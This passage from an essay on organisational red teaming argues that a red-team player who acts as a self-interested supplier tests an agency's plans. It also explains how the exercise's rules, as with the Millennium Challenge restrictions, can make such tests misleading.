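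A supporter of a narrow mandate could accept all this and still ask why a red team should do the work, since management consultants and emergency planners run similar exercises. A red team adds a player who tries to make the plan fail. The agency's own managers might assume the supplier will be reasonable, because they chose it and want the project to go ahead. But to play the supplier well, the red-team member needs to know how suppliers behave.

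The results of such an exercise also depend on its rules. If the organisers forbid the supplier to raise its price, the agency's plan will seem safe, much as Millennium Challenge seemed to validate the concepts it tested after the controllers restricted the red team. A player can also make an opponent so ruthless that every plan fails. The organisers can reduce both problems by fixing the players' powers beforehand, asking outsiders with experience of such contracts whether those powers are realistic, and repeating the exercise with different players. After launch, the agency would still have to track its staff numbers and its supplier's prices.
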